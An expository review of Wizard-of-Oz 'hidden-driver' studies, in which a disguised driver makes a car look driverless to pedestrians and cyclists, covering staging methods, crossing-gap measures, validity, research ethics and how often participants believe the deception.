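# Wizard-of-Oz studies of how people respond to driverless vehicles and robots in traffic, and how well they predict real behaviour

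## What a Wizard-of-Oz study is and what it would mean for one to be valid

A Wizard-of-Oz study is an experiment in which people meet a machine that seems to act on its own, although a hidden person, the wizard, controls it. In traffic research the machine is usually a car. Its driver hides inside a seat costume or steers from a place where nobody expects a driver, so the car looks driverless to pedestrians, cyclists or other motorists. Researchers often call this a "ghost driver" vehicle, though "hidden-driver vehicle" is a plainer name. An automated vehicle, by contrast, is one that software drives, with or without a person on board.

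Researchers began staging these encounters around 2015 because they wanted to know how people would behave around driverless cars and had none to watch. Driverless taxis and delivery robots now operate in public, so researchers can compare how people treat the real machines with how they treated the staged ones. Whether the two match depends on what the studies measured and how closely the behaviour must match.

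### From typed conversations to traffic

The method is named after the Wizard in L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel, who turns out to be a device worked by a man behind a screen. It developed in research on language interfaces. Fraser and Gilbert (1991) reviewed it in *Simulating speech systems* as a way of simulating technology that did not exist yet, and Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993) set out the case for it in *Wizard of Oz Studies*. Their participants typed questions to what they believed was a computer, such as an automated travel agency, and a hidden person sent the answers.

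The deception is needed because people adapt their language to whoever they think they are talking to. Conversations between humans are therefore a poor guide to how someone will address a computer. Conversations with existing computers are not much better, since people adapt to the limits of those too. To find out how people would talk to a better machine, the experimenter has to make them believe they are talking to one.

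The same argument applies to crossing the road if pedestrians adjust to what they think is driving the car. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes "reverse" Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which participants in a driving simulator believe that a human is driving a car that a program controls. In both versions, the experimenter manipulates participants' beliefs about who is in control.

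Traffic researchers also had a more practical motive. Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues explained in *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (2016) that highly automated test vehicles were rare and that independent researchers had little access to them. Moore, Currano and colleagues gave the same reason in *Wizards of WoZ* (2019).

California law also ruled out real prototypes for *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), the Stanford study that introduced the seat costume to this field. Testing rules required a driver behind the steering wheel from September 2014, and the state could not issue permits for driverless testing until April 2, 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Any functioning self-driving car on a Californian street therefore had a person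 in the seat the researchers wanted to be empty.

Apart from access and law, researchers use staged cars because they are usually cheaper than real automated ones and can be made to do things that current software cannot. The shortage of automated cars that led to hidden-driver studies has ended, but researchers still run them. For example, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, used one to test how pedestrians respond to human-like displays on a car.

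### How a pedestrian and a driver settle who goes first

Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford wrote down, step by step, what they expected to happen when a pedestrian and an ordinary car reach a crossing without traffic lights at about the same time. The pedestrian looks at the driver, who looks back and then indicates whether the car will give way. If it will, the car stops, the pedestrian crosses, and the car moves on. If not, the pedestrian waits for the car to pass and crosses behind it. With nobody at the wheel, the sequence breaks down at the exchange of looks. The researchers expected people to try to repair it by searching for a driver, staring at the place where one should be, or asking others about it.

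How much the pedestrian loses depends on how much they relied on those looks. Official safety advice in several places tells pedestrians to make eye contact before they cross. But Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) saw very little deliberate signalling in the 701 encounters they recorded at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. Fewer than 1% of vehicles honked or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. Most pedestrians (89%) looked towards the approaching vehicle, but the study didn't record whether they met the driver's eyes, because observers in a pilot found this too hard to judge from the roadside.

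The same team questioned 144 pedestrians straight after they had crossed. Only 27% reported using eye contact to show the driver that they meant to cross, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. They mostly went by the car's speed and distance. In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2017), Dey and Terken had similarly concluded from video of busy traffic that eye contact plays no major role and that the vehicle's motion matters more.

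This evidence is limited because Lee and colleagues studied roads with a speed limit of about 50 km/h. They warn that gestures and glances may matter more on slower streets, at close range, or when both parties have stopped and are waiting for each other. Rothenbücher and colleagues also cite an older field experiment in which approaching drivers stopped more often when pedestrians stared at them. So a pedestrian may learn little from a driver's face but still influence the driver by looking at them, which isn't possible when the driver's seat is empty.

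Without a driver, pedestrians lose the nod, the wave and the returned glance, along with any sign that somebody awake is in charge. They can still see the car's speed, distance, braking and stopping place. Pedestrians tend to read a stop well short of the crossing as a clearer sign of yielding, according to the research collected in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026). Many designers have tried to replace the missing signals with an external display, known as an eHMI, which uses lights, text or images on the outside of the vehicle to show other road users what it is doing. If Lee and colleagues are right, an empty driver's seat should make little difference as long as the car moves in a familiar way, and most problems should arise in slow and ambiguous encounters.

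### What the studies measure

The simplest measure is the crossing decision, which is whether the person goes in front of the car or waits. In the street, researchers can see this on video, but participants in controlled experiments often only say or signal what they would do. Pedestrians tested by Habibovic and colleagues turned towards the experimenter at the moment when crossing would have felt uncomfortable. In *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* (Petzoldt, 2014), participants watched a video and pressed a key, and neither experiment required anyone to step out in front of a vehicle.

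One decision at one distance is not very informative. If the experimenter varies the gap, meaning the time left before the car arrives, the decisions trace out an S-shaped curve, which researchers usually describe with a logistic function:

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × gap)))

Here b sets how steeply the probability of crossing rises with each extra second of gap, and a and b together set the gap length around which the rise happens. The critical gap is the gap at which a person is as likely to cross as to wait. The probability of crossing is one half when a + b × gap equals zero, so the critical gap is −a/b.

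Invented numbers can illustrate the kind of shift that researchers look for in a hidden-driver study. Let a = −6 and b = 1.5 for an ordinary car. The critical gap is then 6/1.5 = 4 seconds, and the formula gives a crossing probability of 18% at a gap of 3 seconds and 82% at 5 seconds. Now suppose the same people face a car with an empty driver's seat, and a falls to −6.75 while b stays the same. The critical gap rises to 4.5 seconds, and only 32% of them would cross at a 4-second gap, compared with 50% for the ordinary car.

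Real values are of the same order. Petzoldt wrote the curve in a slightly different form, with the 50% point as a parameter, and fitted it separately to each of 48 students who watched simulated cars approach. The average critical gap was 3.57 seconds for a car at 30 km/h and 2.98 seconds at 50 km/h. The students took shorter gaps in front of the faster car, which is more dangerous, probably because they misjudged the time. When asked when the car would arrive, they gave longer estimates for the faster car, and when Petzoldt recalculated the critical gaps from these estimates, the difference almost vanished (3.80 against 3.70 seconds).

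A difference of 20 km/h moved the critical gap by about 0.6 seconds, more than the empty seat did in the invented example. In a staged study, comparing a car with a visible driver to one without is therefore of little use unless both follow the same driving profile, meaning the same planned speed and position throughout the approach. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) partly avoids this problem by replacing the gap in seconds with a visual cue to collision. A logistic model built on that cue predicted crossing well across different speeds.

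Comparing critical gaps between papers also requires checking how each paper defines the term. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of automated truck platoons, defines the critical gap as the time at which a pedestrian would not attempt to cross. This differs from the 50% point, which is also called the critical gap and measured in seconds.

The critical gap is a suitable measure for cars that keep coming. For a car that may be about to stop, researchers often use intention recognition time, which is how long a participant takes to signal that they know whether the car will yield. A short time is a good result only if the participant is right, so researchers also need to count errors.

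Gaze, which researchers take from eye trackers or code from video, is harder to interpret. A long look at a driverless car might reflect caution, confusion or curiosity. Walking speed varies for reasons unrelated to automation, even though it seems more objective than gaze. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) reports average speeds of 1.49 metres per second at zebra crossings and 1.74 at pelican crossings, where pedestrians have a signal. A study that staged its driverless car at one kind of crossing and its ordinary car at the other could mistake the difference between crossings for a sizeable effect of automation.

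Almost every study also uses questionnaires, on which participants rate how safe they felt or how far they trusted the car. These are easy to administer, but Rasouli and Tsotsos list the standard complaints: people answer with a bias, are not always honest, and do not always remember the situation well. Trust ratings also can't be used to predict behaviour until somebody shows that people who give high ratings step out sooner.

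### Absolute, relative and predictive validity

Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that pedestrians on real streets have a critical gap of 4.0 seconds for ordinary cars and 4.5 seconds for driverless ones. A study method that gives 4.0 and 4.5 has absolute validity, meaning that it produces the same numbers as the real situation. A method that gives 3.2 and 3.6 gets both numbers wrong but correctly shows that people leave more room in front of the driverless car. It has relative validity, meaning that the direction and order of the effects are correct.

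The kind of validity a study needs depends on how its results will be used. Relative validity is enough for a designer choosing the better of two external displays. An engineer deciding how long a driverless taxi should wait for a hesitating pedestrian needs accurate times in seconds, so a method that gets only the direction of an effect right is not enough.

A staged study has predictive validity if its results match what people later do around the real machine, whether in absolute or only relative terms. Researchers can run the same crossing in virtual reality and with a hidden-driver vehicle and compare the results. Agreement between the two is useful evidence, but both are simulations and could share an error. For years no better comparison was available. Habibovic and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the validity of their methods was hard to prove because there was no real system to compare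 them with.

### What a staged study has to assume

Until a real machine is available for comparison, a claim of predictive validity rests on three assumptions: that people believe the vehicle drives itself, that the wizard drives as the machine would, and that people behave as they ordinarily would outside the study. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken-language systems, lists similar conditions for speech research. A human must be able to imitate the system, the experimenters must be able to specify in advance how it will behave, and the simulation must be convincing.

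The assumption that researchers can most easily test is that participants believe the deception. Dahlbäck and colleagues interviewed every participant afterwards. In their early experiments nobody had suspected a human, and in a later set of 60 dialogues two people had. Traffic researchers call such a test a manipulation check. It establishes whether participants perceived what the experimenter intended, in this case that nobody was driving. A person typing at a terminal cannot avoid noticing the computer, but a pedestrian can easily cross in front of a car without looking into it, and one who does see an empty seat must still conclude that software is driving. The measured effect shrinks when some participants don't notice the seat or don't draw that conclusion. If an empty seat adds half a second to the critical gap for pedestrians who notice it, and only 80% do, the average shift will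 be 0.4 seconds.

Imitation is a more awkward problem, because in the early years nobody knew what the wizard should imitate. Rothenbücher and colleagues knew of no industry standard for how automated cars drive, only anecdotes that they were slow, so they trained their driver to attract attention instead. That was reasonable for a first trial of the method, but we can learn little from it about how a commercial driverless taxi will approach a crossing.

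A wizard given a specification may still be unable to follow it. Dahlbäck and colleagues noted that people are flexible where computers are rigid, and their wizards needed menus of ready-made answers to be quick and consistent enough. The handbook chapter adds that errors are especially hard to fake. A wizard cannot misrecognise exactly 5% of words on purpose, and presumably a driver cannot brake for a shadow the way faulty software would. Human driving also varies from one approach to the next, and Habibovic and colleagues thought it likely that wizard and participant adapt to each other during a trial. If so, a smooth encounter might be partly due to a considerate human driver, whose influence the experiment was supposed to remove.

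Researchers could at least measure how well their wizards perform, but in the neighbouring field of human-robot interaction they seldom reported doing so. Riek reviewed 54 experiments from 2001 to 2011 in *Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI* (2012) and found that 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand.

The assumption about the setting concerns participants' reasons for acting. Someone standing at a kerb because an experimenter asked them to has nowhere to go and no reason to hurry. They may also trust the experimenter not to let a car hit them. Dahlbäck and colleagues gave what still seems the best answer to this objection, which is that role-playing damages some measures more than others. A person pretending to book a holiday will not compare hotels as carefully as a real customer, but will probably use pronouns normally, because people have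 little control over them. By the same reasoning, a participant's stated willingness to cross is more suspect than the timing of their glances.

Hiding the experiment from passers-by stops them from role-playing, but an empty car still seems strange to them. Rothenbücher and colleagues relied on that strangeness. They designed their study as a "breaching" experiment, which breaks a social expectation to see how people react. The expectation was that every car has a driver behind the wheel. That was a safe assumption in 2015, but it no longer is in places where driverless taxis pass every few minutes. Some of what the early studies recorded may have been a novelty effect, a reaction to something unfamiliar that fades as people get used to it.

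## How a driverless car is staged

To convince pedestrians that nobody is driving, researchers have to hide a driver who can still see the road, reach the wheel and brake in time. A better hiding place usually gives the driver a worse view of the road, so many practical decisions in these studies involve balancing how well the driver is hidden against how well they can see.

### Hiding the driver

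Researchers usually stage a driverless car by disguising the driver as a car seat. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) cites eleven papers that used a seat costume, three that used a tinted windscreen and two that used mirror film.

Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford report that they took the idea of disguising the driver as a car seat from a prank video on YouTube. They shaped the outline of a seat in wire mesh, stiffened it with papier-mâché and pulled an ordinary seat cover over it. Around the head, they covered the mesh only with sheer black fabric so that the driver could see ahead and to the sides. The driver wore black clothes and gloves, put both arms through openings in the cover and steered by holding the bottom of the wheel.

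A driver can wear a costume that makes the driver's seat look empty, while the real steering wheel turns with no visible hands on it, as it would in a driverless car. The same person can also drive the same car without the costume, which allows a fair but imperfect comparison with ordinary driving. When Berge and colleagues did this in Delft, their driver held the bottom of the wheel when in costume, and otherwise held the top and looked straight at the approaching cyclist. A driver who is looking through fabric and gripping the wheel from below may brake differently.

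The costume is least convincing at close range. Large, Hallewell and colleagues designed theirs in *Ghost Busting* (2023) to fool a passing pedestrian who glances into the car. Someone who stops and looks through the side window is much more likely to notice the driver. A costume also can't simulate an automated car in which someone sits at the wheel but isn't driving, such as an owner who is reading.

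Researchers can make a car appear to drive itself by using one built for the other side of the road. Habibovic and colleagues took a right-hand-drive Volvo V40 in Gothenburg, where drivers normally sit on the left, hid its steering wheel from view and fitted a dummy wheel on the left. The real driver then looked like a passenger. A second person behind the dummy wheel could look for eye contact, talk on the phone or read a newspaper while the car was moving. Rothenbücher and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for later work, with the supposed driver eating or putting on makeup.

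This method is less good at simulating an empty car. When the fake driver got out, pedestrians could still see the real driver in the right-hand seat, which looked like the passenger seat. That resembles a driverless taxi with a customer in front, but a suspicious pedestrian might suspect that the occupant is driving. A dummy wheel also stays still in a turn unless it is linked to the real one, though this matters little when the car approaches in a straight line.

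Mirror film hides the driver from people outside the car. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, used a left-hand-drive Toyota Prius in Japan, where drivers normally sit on the right. An expert driver sat on the left behind the film, and the right-hand seat had a dummy steering wheel. The researchers could put a fake driver in that seat for the ordinary-car trials and leave it empty for the automated ones, while the real driver kept the same position and view throughout, which is an advantage over the costume. However, a reflective surface on one side of a car looks odd, and the film hides people only while the outside is brighter than the cabin. It also reduces the light that reaches the driver.

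Hiding the person in the driver's seat can be useful even when software drives the car, because pedestrians could otherwise attribute the car's behaviour to that person. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a real automated car approached a crosswalk with a backup driver hidden behind the sun visor. The driver never intervened during the experiments.

### Sensors, stickers and displays

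A car with an empty driver's seat still looks much like any other car, so the Stanford team added a laser scanner to the roof of their Volkswagen e-Golf, radar units to its front corners, and cameras. They also put stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" on the bonnet and doors. The components came from working automated cars but were not connected (Sirkin, Baltodano and colleagues, 2016, *Embodied Design Improvisation for Autonomous Vehicles*).

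Sirkin and colleagues report that these props drew attention to the car and that most people stared at it for a while, which they say explains why so many saw that the driver was missing. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes another street study with a staged car. Berge and colleagues quote its similar admission that few people would probably have noticed without the props.

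The props help the deception but change what the study measures. A pedestrian who hesitates in front of the Stanford car may be reacting to the empty seat, the strange equipment, or the sticker announcing a university experiment. The sticker might even make people bolder, if they assume a university wouldn't let its car hit them. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test all four combinations of props or no props and a visible or hidden driver. If people hesitate just as long in front of the car with props when they can see a driver as when they can't, the empty seat isn't the cause.

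Liu and colleagues' two conditions also differed in more than whether anybody sat at the wheel. The researchers put a striking marker on the bonnet to show that the car was in automated mode, and in the ordinary-car trials the fake driver waved participants across after the car stopped.

An external display also needs an operator. In Nottingham, Large and colleagues fixed a panel and a strip of coloured lights to the front of a Nissan Leaf, and a second researcher in the back seat changed the message by pressing buttons. The display had one mode for scanning the road and three for giving way, for pedestrians on the left, on the right or on both sides. This car therefore had two wizards, and the timing of the signal depended on how well they coordinated. If the researcher in the back pressed the button half a second after the driver began to brake, pedestrians could notice the braking first,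 and the display would seem less useful than it might be in a car where one program controls both.

### Bringing the car and the pedestrian together

The car and the pedestrian must reach the crossing at about the same time, because a pedestrian who arrives after the car has left provides no data. Before the study, the Stanford team looked for a waiting area near each site, with little traffic and enough room to park. All five members carried two-way radios. When the coordinator saw somebody walking towards the crossing, he told the driver the person's direction, speed and distance, and whether they were alone. The driver then set off, aiming to arrive just as the person was about to cross. Rothenbücher and colleagues found this quite challenging. They suggested instead training the driver to take a fixed time from the waiting area to the crossing, and marking the spot on the pavement from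 which an average walker needs the same time.

The mark's position is easy to calculate when the car is already moving. At 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, a car 40 metres away reaches the crossing in 40/8.33 = 4.8 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.4 × 4.8 = 6.7 metres in that time, so the mark should be 6.7 metres before the crossing.

A car that starts from rest needs longer. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches 30 km/h after 4.2 seconds and 17.4 metres. It covers the remaining 22.6 metres at that speed in 2.7 seconds, for a total of 6.9 seconds. Allowing another second for the spotter to speak and the driver to react brings the total to 7.9 seconds and moves the mark back to 11 metres.

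But people don't all walk at 1.4 metres per second. Someone walking at 1.2 takes 9.2 seconds to cover the 11 metres and arrives 1.3 seconds after the car, while someone walking at 1.6 arrives a second before it. Both errors are larger than the 0.6-second effect of vehicle speed in Petzoldt's experiment. The driver can correct them by speeding up or slowing down, but then the driving profile varies between trials in response to the pedestrian. It seems better to keep the profile fixed, accept that the gaps will vary, and measure each one from the video.

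The mark also depends on what the car will do. Suppose the moving car from the first example brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops at the crossing. It now takes 6.2 seconds to get there. A pedestrian who started from the 6.7-metre mark still arrives after 4.8 seconds, when the car is 3 metres away and travelling at 15 km/h. For the pedestrian to arrive as the car stops, the mark should be 8.7 metres from the crossing.

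Even with perfect timing, researchers can't control when a pedestrian notices the car. At Stanford, some people saw it well before it reached the pavement and others were looking at their phones, so they deliberated for very different lengths of time. Rothenbücher and colleagues accepted this variation because their study was exploratory.

Researchers have more control when they recruit participants. Habibovic and colleagues stood each person about half a metre from the road, beside an imaginary zebra crossing, and sent the car past. Berge and colleagues had cyclists ride a 530-metre loop, so each met the car about every 135 seconds. The car came towards the cycle path and stopped about 1.5 metres short of it. The researchers had chosen this distance in pilot tests because it left cyclists unsure who would go first. Trials with and without a visible driver ran in orders such as absent, present,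 present, absent, which needs two costume changes in four trials instead of the three needed for strict alternation.

### Training, visibility and speed

The Stanford driver first practised each course without the costume, then got used to wearing it in the waiting area (at the crosswalk site only), and finally drove each course in costume when no pedestrians were about. He moved on from each stage only when he felt comfortable. Comfort is a weak criterion, since people can get used to a restricted view without seeing any better. A stricter test would measure how soon the driver brakes when somebody steps into view from different angles at a safe distance.

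Organisations that run these studies on public roads say the driver can see well enough. In August 2017, a man dressed as a seat drove a van around Arlington, Virginia. PYMNTS's *Did You Hear The One About The Man Dressed Up* quoted Virginia Tech's assurance that the driver could still "safely monitor and respond to surroundings", but gave no measurements.

Driving slowly compensates for a poor view. If a driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 13 metres. At 7 km/h, the speed that Habibovic and colleagues used, it stops in just over 2 metres. If the costume or film delays the driver's reaction by another half second, the car travels about 4 metres further at 30 km/h and 1 metre further at 7 km/h. Liu and colleagues also kept their car slow, with a maximum of 8 km/h and an average of about 4 km/h, and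 the car in Delft drove at about 10 km/h.

These speeds are sensible for safety but limit what we can conclude from the results. A car at 7 km/h is only slightly faster than a brisk walk and takes more than 20 seconds to cover 40 metres. If drivers' gestures and glances matter most on slow streets, as Lee and colleagues suspected, these studies would overestimate the effect of an empty driver's seat on faster roads.

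Researchers who recruit participants can also close the site to the public. Berge and colleagues worked at weekends, fenced off the test area and posted guards where people might enter. Liu and colleagues blocked public access to an underground car park at Toyota Stadium, and Habibovic and colleagues used a dead-end street on a university campus. On Stanford's open campus, the coordinator sent away people who came too close to the car or lingered.

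A team on an open street should also agree on a stop word for the radio, but only as a backup. If the spotter needs half a second to say it and the driver another second to react, a car at 30 km/h travels 12.5 metres before it starts to brake. The driver therefore has to be able to handle an emergency alone, and shouldn't drive on the road in a costume without being able to see well enough to do that.

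### Consent, deception and debriefing

The Ghost Driver study depended on passers-by not knowing about the experiment, so they could not consent in advance. Stanford's research compliance office approved the study on that basis. The team filmed people without telling them, on the grounds that the area was open to the public, and afterwards explained the study's purpose to those who stopped to talk. They analysed all the footage but showed a person's video in research meetings or publications only with that person's consent.

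The cameras recorded 67 people, and the team interviewed 30 of them. Some of the others were in a hurry and didn't stop, so they may never have found out what they had taken part in. This matters because on the second day the researchers had the car approach faster, stop later and then briefly start again just as the pedestrian was about to cross, to imitate faulty detection. Someone who left without an explanation might reasonably have concluded that self-driving cars do this, although a person had done it on purpose.

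The interviews raised a separate ethical problem. Interviewers had to explain the study before asking for consent, but explaining too much would have spoiled the questions about what people had believed. One question asked whether "the fact that the car was autonomous" had influenced the person's behaviour, so the researchers were now stating something false as well as hiding a driver.

With recruited participants, the deception can be milder or more direct. Berge and colleagues' cyclists all gave written consent. The researchers told them nothing about automation before the first session, said before the second that the car was sometimes in automated mode, and explained at the end how it had really worked. Habibovic and colleagues told pedestrians only that they would interact with a vehicle. Liu and colleagues told theirs that the car was driverless and had advanced sensors that could detect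 pedestrians, which they describe in their paper as false information. They also said that the car would stop before a line marked by two pylons, which presumably reassured participants and may have made them more willing to cross than a stranger on the street would be.

Habibovic and colleagues recommend debriefing by e-mail after the study is over, because participants from the same campus may know each other and one who learns the secret early could tell the rest. They add that e-mail spares people from learning face to face that they were deceived. They saw no sign that anyone was offended, but e-mail gives researchers little chance to see how people react. Waiting also leaves participants with a false belief until the study ends, and e-mail requires an address, which passers-by haven't given. A public notice after a street study ends would reach at least some of them.

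Waiting to explain the experiment can also fail. In Arlington, a television journalist discovered the hidden driver before the researchers had disclosed the study, IBTimes UK reported. Virginia Tech then acknowledged the experiment, and Ford later admitted its part. After such coverage, people in the area have good reason to look for a hidden driver in the next car that looks empty.

Researchers can also put less effort into the deception. In another Stanford project that Sirkin and colleagues describe, passengers rode beside a driver concealed by a foam-board partition. The team meant the partition only to support the illusion, not to deceive the passengers, yet about a quarter believed the car was fully autonomous. Passengers who have agreed to play along are in a different position from pedestrians deciding whether to step into the road, but the result suggests researchers should check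 how much deception a study needs.

These studies may also harm the wizards. Rea, Geiskkovitch and Young warn in *Wizard of Awwws* that social robotics researchers can be negatively affected when a protocol requires them to deceive, antagonise or argue with participants. A driver told to lurch towards strangers seems to be in a similar position, with the added worry of hitting someone.

### What a study should report

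Riek followed her 2012 review of robot experiments with reporting guidelines, written as questions about the robot, the user, the wizard and the study in general. They cover most of what a reader needs to know about a staged car. The right-hand column of the table lists versions of them adapted to traffic.

| Part of the study | Questions in Riek's guidelines | What a traffic study should report |
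|---|---|---|
| Robot | How many robots were there, and of what kind? Which parts were autonomous and which did the wizard control? | The vehicle, its props and displays, the method of concealment, and any driver assistance left switched on |
| User | How many people took part, and how did researchers find and instruct them? Did the simulation convince them? What did they expect? | The number of people and of encounters, the exact instructions, the manipulation check, and participants' earlier experience of driverless vehicles |
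| Wizard | How many wizards were there, and who were they? Did they know the hypothesis? How did researchers train them and control their actions, perceptions and errors? | The planned and measured speed, where braking began, the cue for braking, the stopping place, failed trials, and practice in the costume |
| General | Where did the study take place, and what stayed constant? Was it part of an iterative design process? Does the paper discuss the method's limitations? | The road layout, traffic, light and windscreen glare, any change of driving style between days, and safety arrangements |

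Riek distinguishes between what wizards produce (the actions they can make the robot perform) and what they recognise (how they perceive and interpret the user). Of the experiments she reviewed, 90.7% constrained production but only 11% constrained recognition.

In a staged car, production is the driving profile and recognition is the driver's cue to brake. A driver may follow a speed plan exactly and still respond to a pedestrian's posture or glance in a way that software would not. Telling the driver to brake at a fixed point on the road, whatever the pedestrian does, removes that influence, but the car then doesn't react to anyone. If the driver is told to brake when the pedestrian's foot reaches the kerb, the car can react to some extent, and researchers can still write the rule down and check on video that the driver followed it.

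It is harder to keep the hypothesis from influencing the driver, because drivers always know whether they are wearing the costume. Researchers can avoid telling the driver what result they expect, and they can log the car's speed to check whether it approached the same way in both conditions. Rothenbücher and colleagues describe the car as approaching faster and stopping later on the second day, but they give no speeds, so another team could not copy the driving nearly as closely as the costume.

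Studies should also report failed trials. Berge and colleagues report that they left out one trial's eye-tracking data because the car did not drive after an experimenter made an error. Knowing how often such errors occur helps readers judge how consistent the wizard was in the remaining trials.

### Presenting a programmed vehicle as human-driven

The reverse Wizard-of-Oz studies covered by *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* use a simulated car that can repeat its movements exactly, and they don't need a costume to hide a driver. Researchers have used them to study overtaking on rural roads and the negotiation of narrow passages.

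In a hidden-driver study, a person drives the car while participants believe a machine is in control. The reverse design uses a programmed car that participants believe a person is driving. An experimenter who tested both kinds of driving with both beliefs could tell how much of people's response comes from the car's movement and how much from what they think is driving it. The programmed car usually follows a simple script, however, and does not react to other drivers as a real automated vehicle would, so participants in either design learn little about how such a vehicle responds to them.

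Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati's *The Oz of Wizard* (2009) describes the reverse of a Wizard-of-Oz study, with researchers simulating the human to evaluate the robot. Engineers do this when they test driving software against computer-generated pedestrians. Such tests can show whether the software copes with the pedestrians its designers imagined, but they provide no new evidence about how real pedestrians behave.

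## Do people believe the staging, and can a hidden driver imitate a machine?

### How many people believe the car drives itself

Rothenbücher and colleagues asked 30 of the people who met their car at Stanford what they thought was driving it. Twenty-six (87%) thought the car drove itself, two were unsure and two suspected remote control. Twenty-four (80%) had noticed that no driver was visible, four were unsure and two had not noticed. With so few interviewees, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 70 to 95% for belief and 63 to 90% for noticing.

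These intervals allow only for chance. Pedestrians chose whether to stop and talk, and Rothenbücher and colleagues acknowledge that those who did may have liked the car more or been more interested in it than the rest. The interviewees were presumably all at the crosswalk, since the team could not safely stop the cyclists at the second site, a traffic circle. The cameras recorded 49 people at the crosswalk, so 19 of them gave no answer. The share of all 49 who believed the car drove itself could therefore be anywhere from 53%, if none of those 19 believed it, to 92%, if all of them did.

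The interviewers began with open questions about the experience. Later they asked "Did you think the car was moving on its own?" and then whether the person could tell that there was no driver. That last question implies that there was no driver, and the published counts don't show how many people had mentioned the missing driver before hearing it.

In Nottingham, Large and colleagues found that a much smaller share of people believed the car was driving itself. Of the 64 people who answered their survey, 33 (52%) said it was, 20 were not sure and 11 said it wasn't. Their paper combines "yes" and "not sure" to report a figure of over 80%. Counted the same way, the Stanford figure would be 93%. The Nottingham car had displays but no fake sensors or stickers labelling it autonomous, and a researcher sat in full view in the back. Respondents could also fill in the survey later, when they may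 have remembered less.

Berge and colleagues list the share of participants who believed the staging in earlier studies. It was 97 to 100% in three studies, 60 to 88% in seven, and 40% in one. The lowest figure comes from *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, a closed-road experiment with 24 participants in which the real driver controlled the car from the passenger seat.

Studies also differ in what they count as belief. Habibovic and colleagues report that all 13 of their pedestrians in Gothenburg believed they were meeting an automated vehicle, but that some could not grasp that the car was in automated mode when the driver's seat was empty. When the fake driver read a newspaper or talked on the phone, most participants felt unsafe and did not suspect automation, presumably because they thought the driver was careless. Nobody suspected the hidden driver, but that is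 a weaker result than everybody believing that software was driving the car. The researchers concluded that they should have told participants to expect an automated vehicle.

### What cyclists notice

Questioning only people who met a hidden driver also leaves it unclear whether those who reported no driver saw an empty seat or could not see through the windscreen. Berge and colleagues cite a study by Hensch and colleagues in which 79% of participants correctly reported that there was no driver, but only 52% recognised a visible driver, presumably because of glare. If the other 48% all reported an empty car, hiding the driver raised the rate of such reports by only 31 percentage points.

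For this reason, Berge and colleagues counted errors in both directions in their Delft experiment. Their 37 cyclists wore eye-tracking glasses and passed the car four times in each of two sessions. The driver wore the seat costume on half of the passes. In the first session, the riders had not yet heard anything about automation and cycled as usual. An interviewer then asked them what they had looked at and whether anything had stood out.

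Eleven of the 37 (30%) mentioned that the car sometimes had no driver. Another 19 mentioned a driver but never said that one was missing, and seven did not mention a driver. More than 30% may have noticed, since a rider could see an empty seat and not bring it up.

In the second session, after the researchers had mentioned the automated mode, the riders had to call out "Yes, driver" or "No driver" as soon as they could tell. They also had to read two letters from a sign 23 metres before they reached the car, which stopped them from staring at the car the whole way. Three riders' recordings were lost to a software error. The other 34 riders were right on 127 of 136 passes (93%), and six of them made all nine mistakes. The riders missed a visible driver five times and reported a driver when none was visible four times, so they did not favour either answer.

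Attention seems to explain most of the difference between 30% and 93%. Riders looked at the car at least once on 88% of passes in the first session and 95% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the share of time they spent looking at it in the ten seconds before passing rose from 27% to 45%. When the car was 5 to 10 metres away, the share rose from about 26% to 65%, and their gaze clustered around the driver's seat. From further away, uninstructed riders had often looked at the ground in front of the car, perhaps to anticipate where it was going.

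The detection task also changed how people rode. Their top speed averaged 18.1 km/h in both sessions, but their slowest speed fell from 86% to 84% of the top speed, whether or not a driver was visible. Researchers therefore can't treat riding during such a task as natural. The sessions always came in the same order, so practice or boredom may have contributed to the difference.

Meeting the car for the first time affected riders more than the task did. In the first session, riders slowed to 82% of their top speed on the first pass and to about 88% on the other three. Most pedestrians in a street study meet the car only once, so their behaviour may resemble that first pass more than the later ones.

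### Noticing, believing and acting

Berge and colleagues did not measure how many riders believed that software was driving, but their impression from the debriefing was that riders generally did. People who notice an empty seat can still suspect remote control or a prank. In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020), 101 people watched videos of hidden-driver vehicles. Noticing that no driver was visible was the only significant predictor of believing the car was autonomous. Fewer people believed it was autonomous on video than in the street.

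People can believe that a car drives itself without noticing that the driver's seat is empty. At Stanford, 26 people believed it but only 24 noticed the empty seat, so at least two believed it without being sure that the seat was empty. The stickers on the car may have been enough to convince them.

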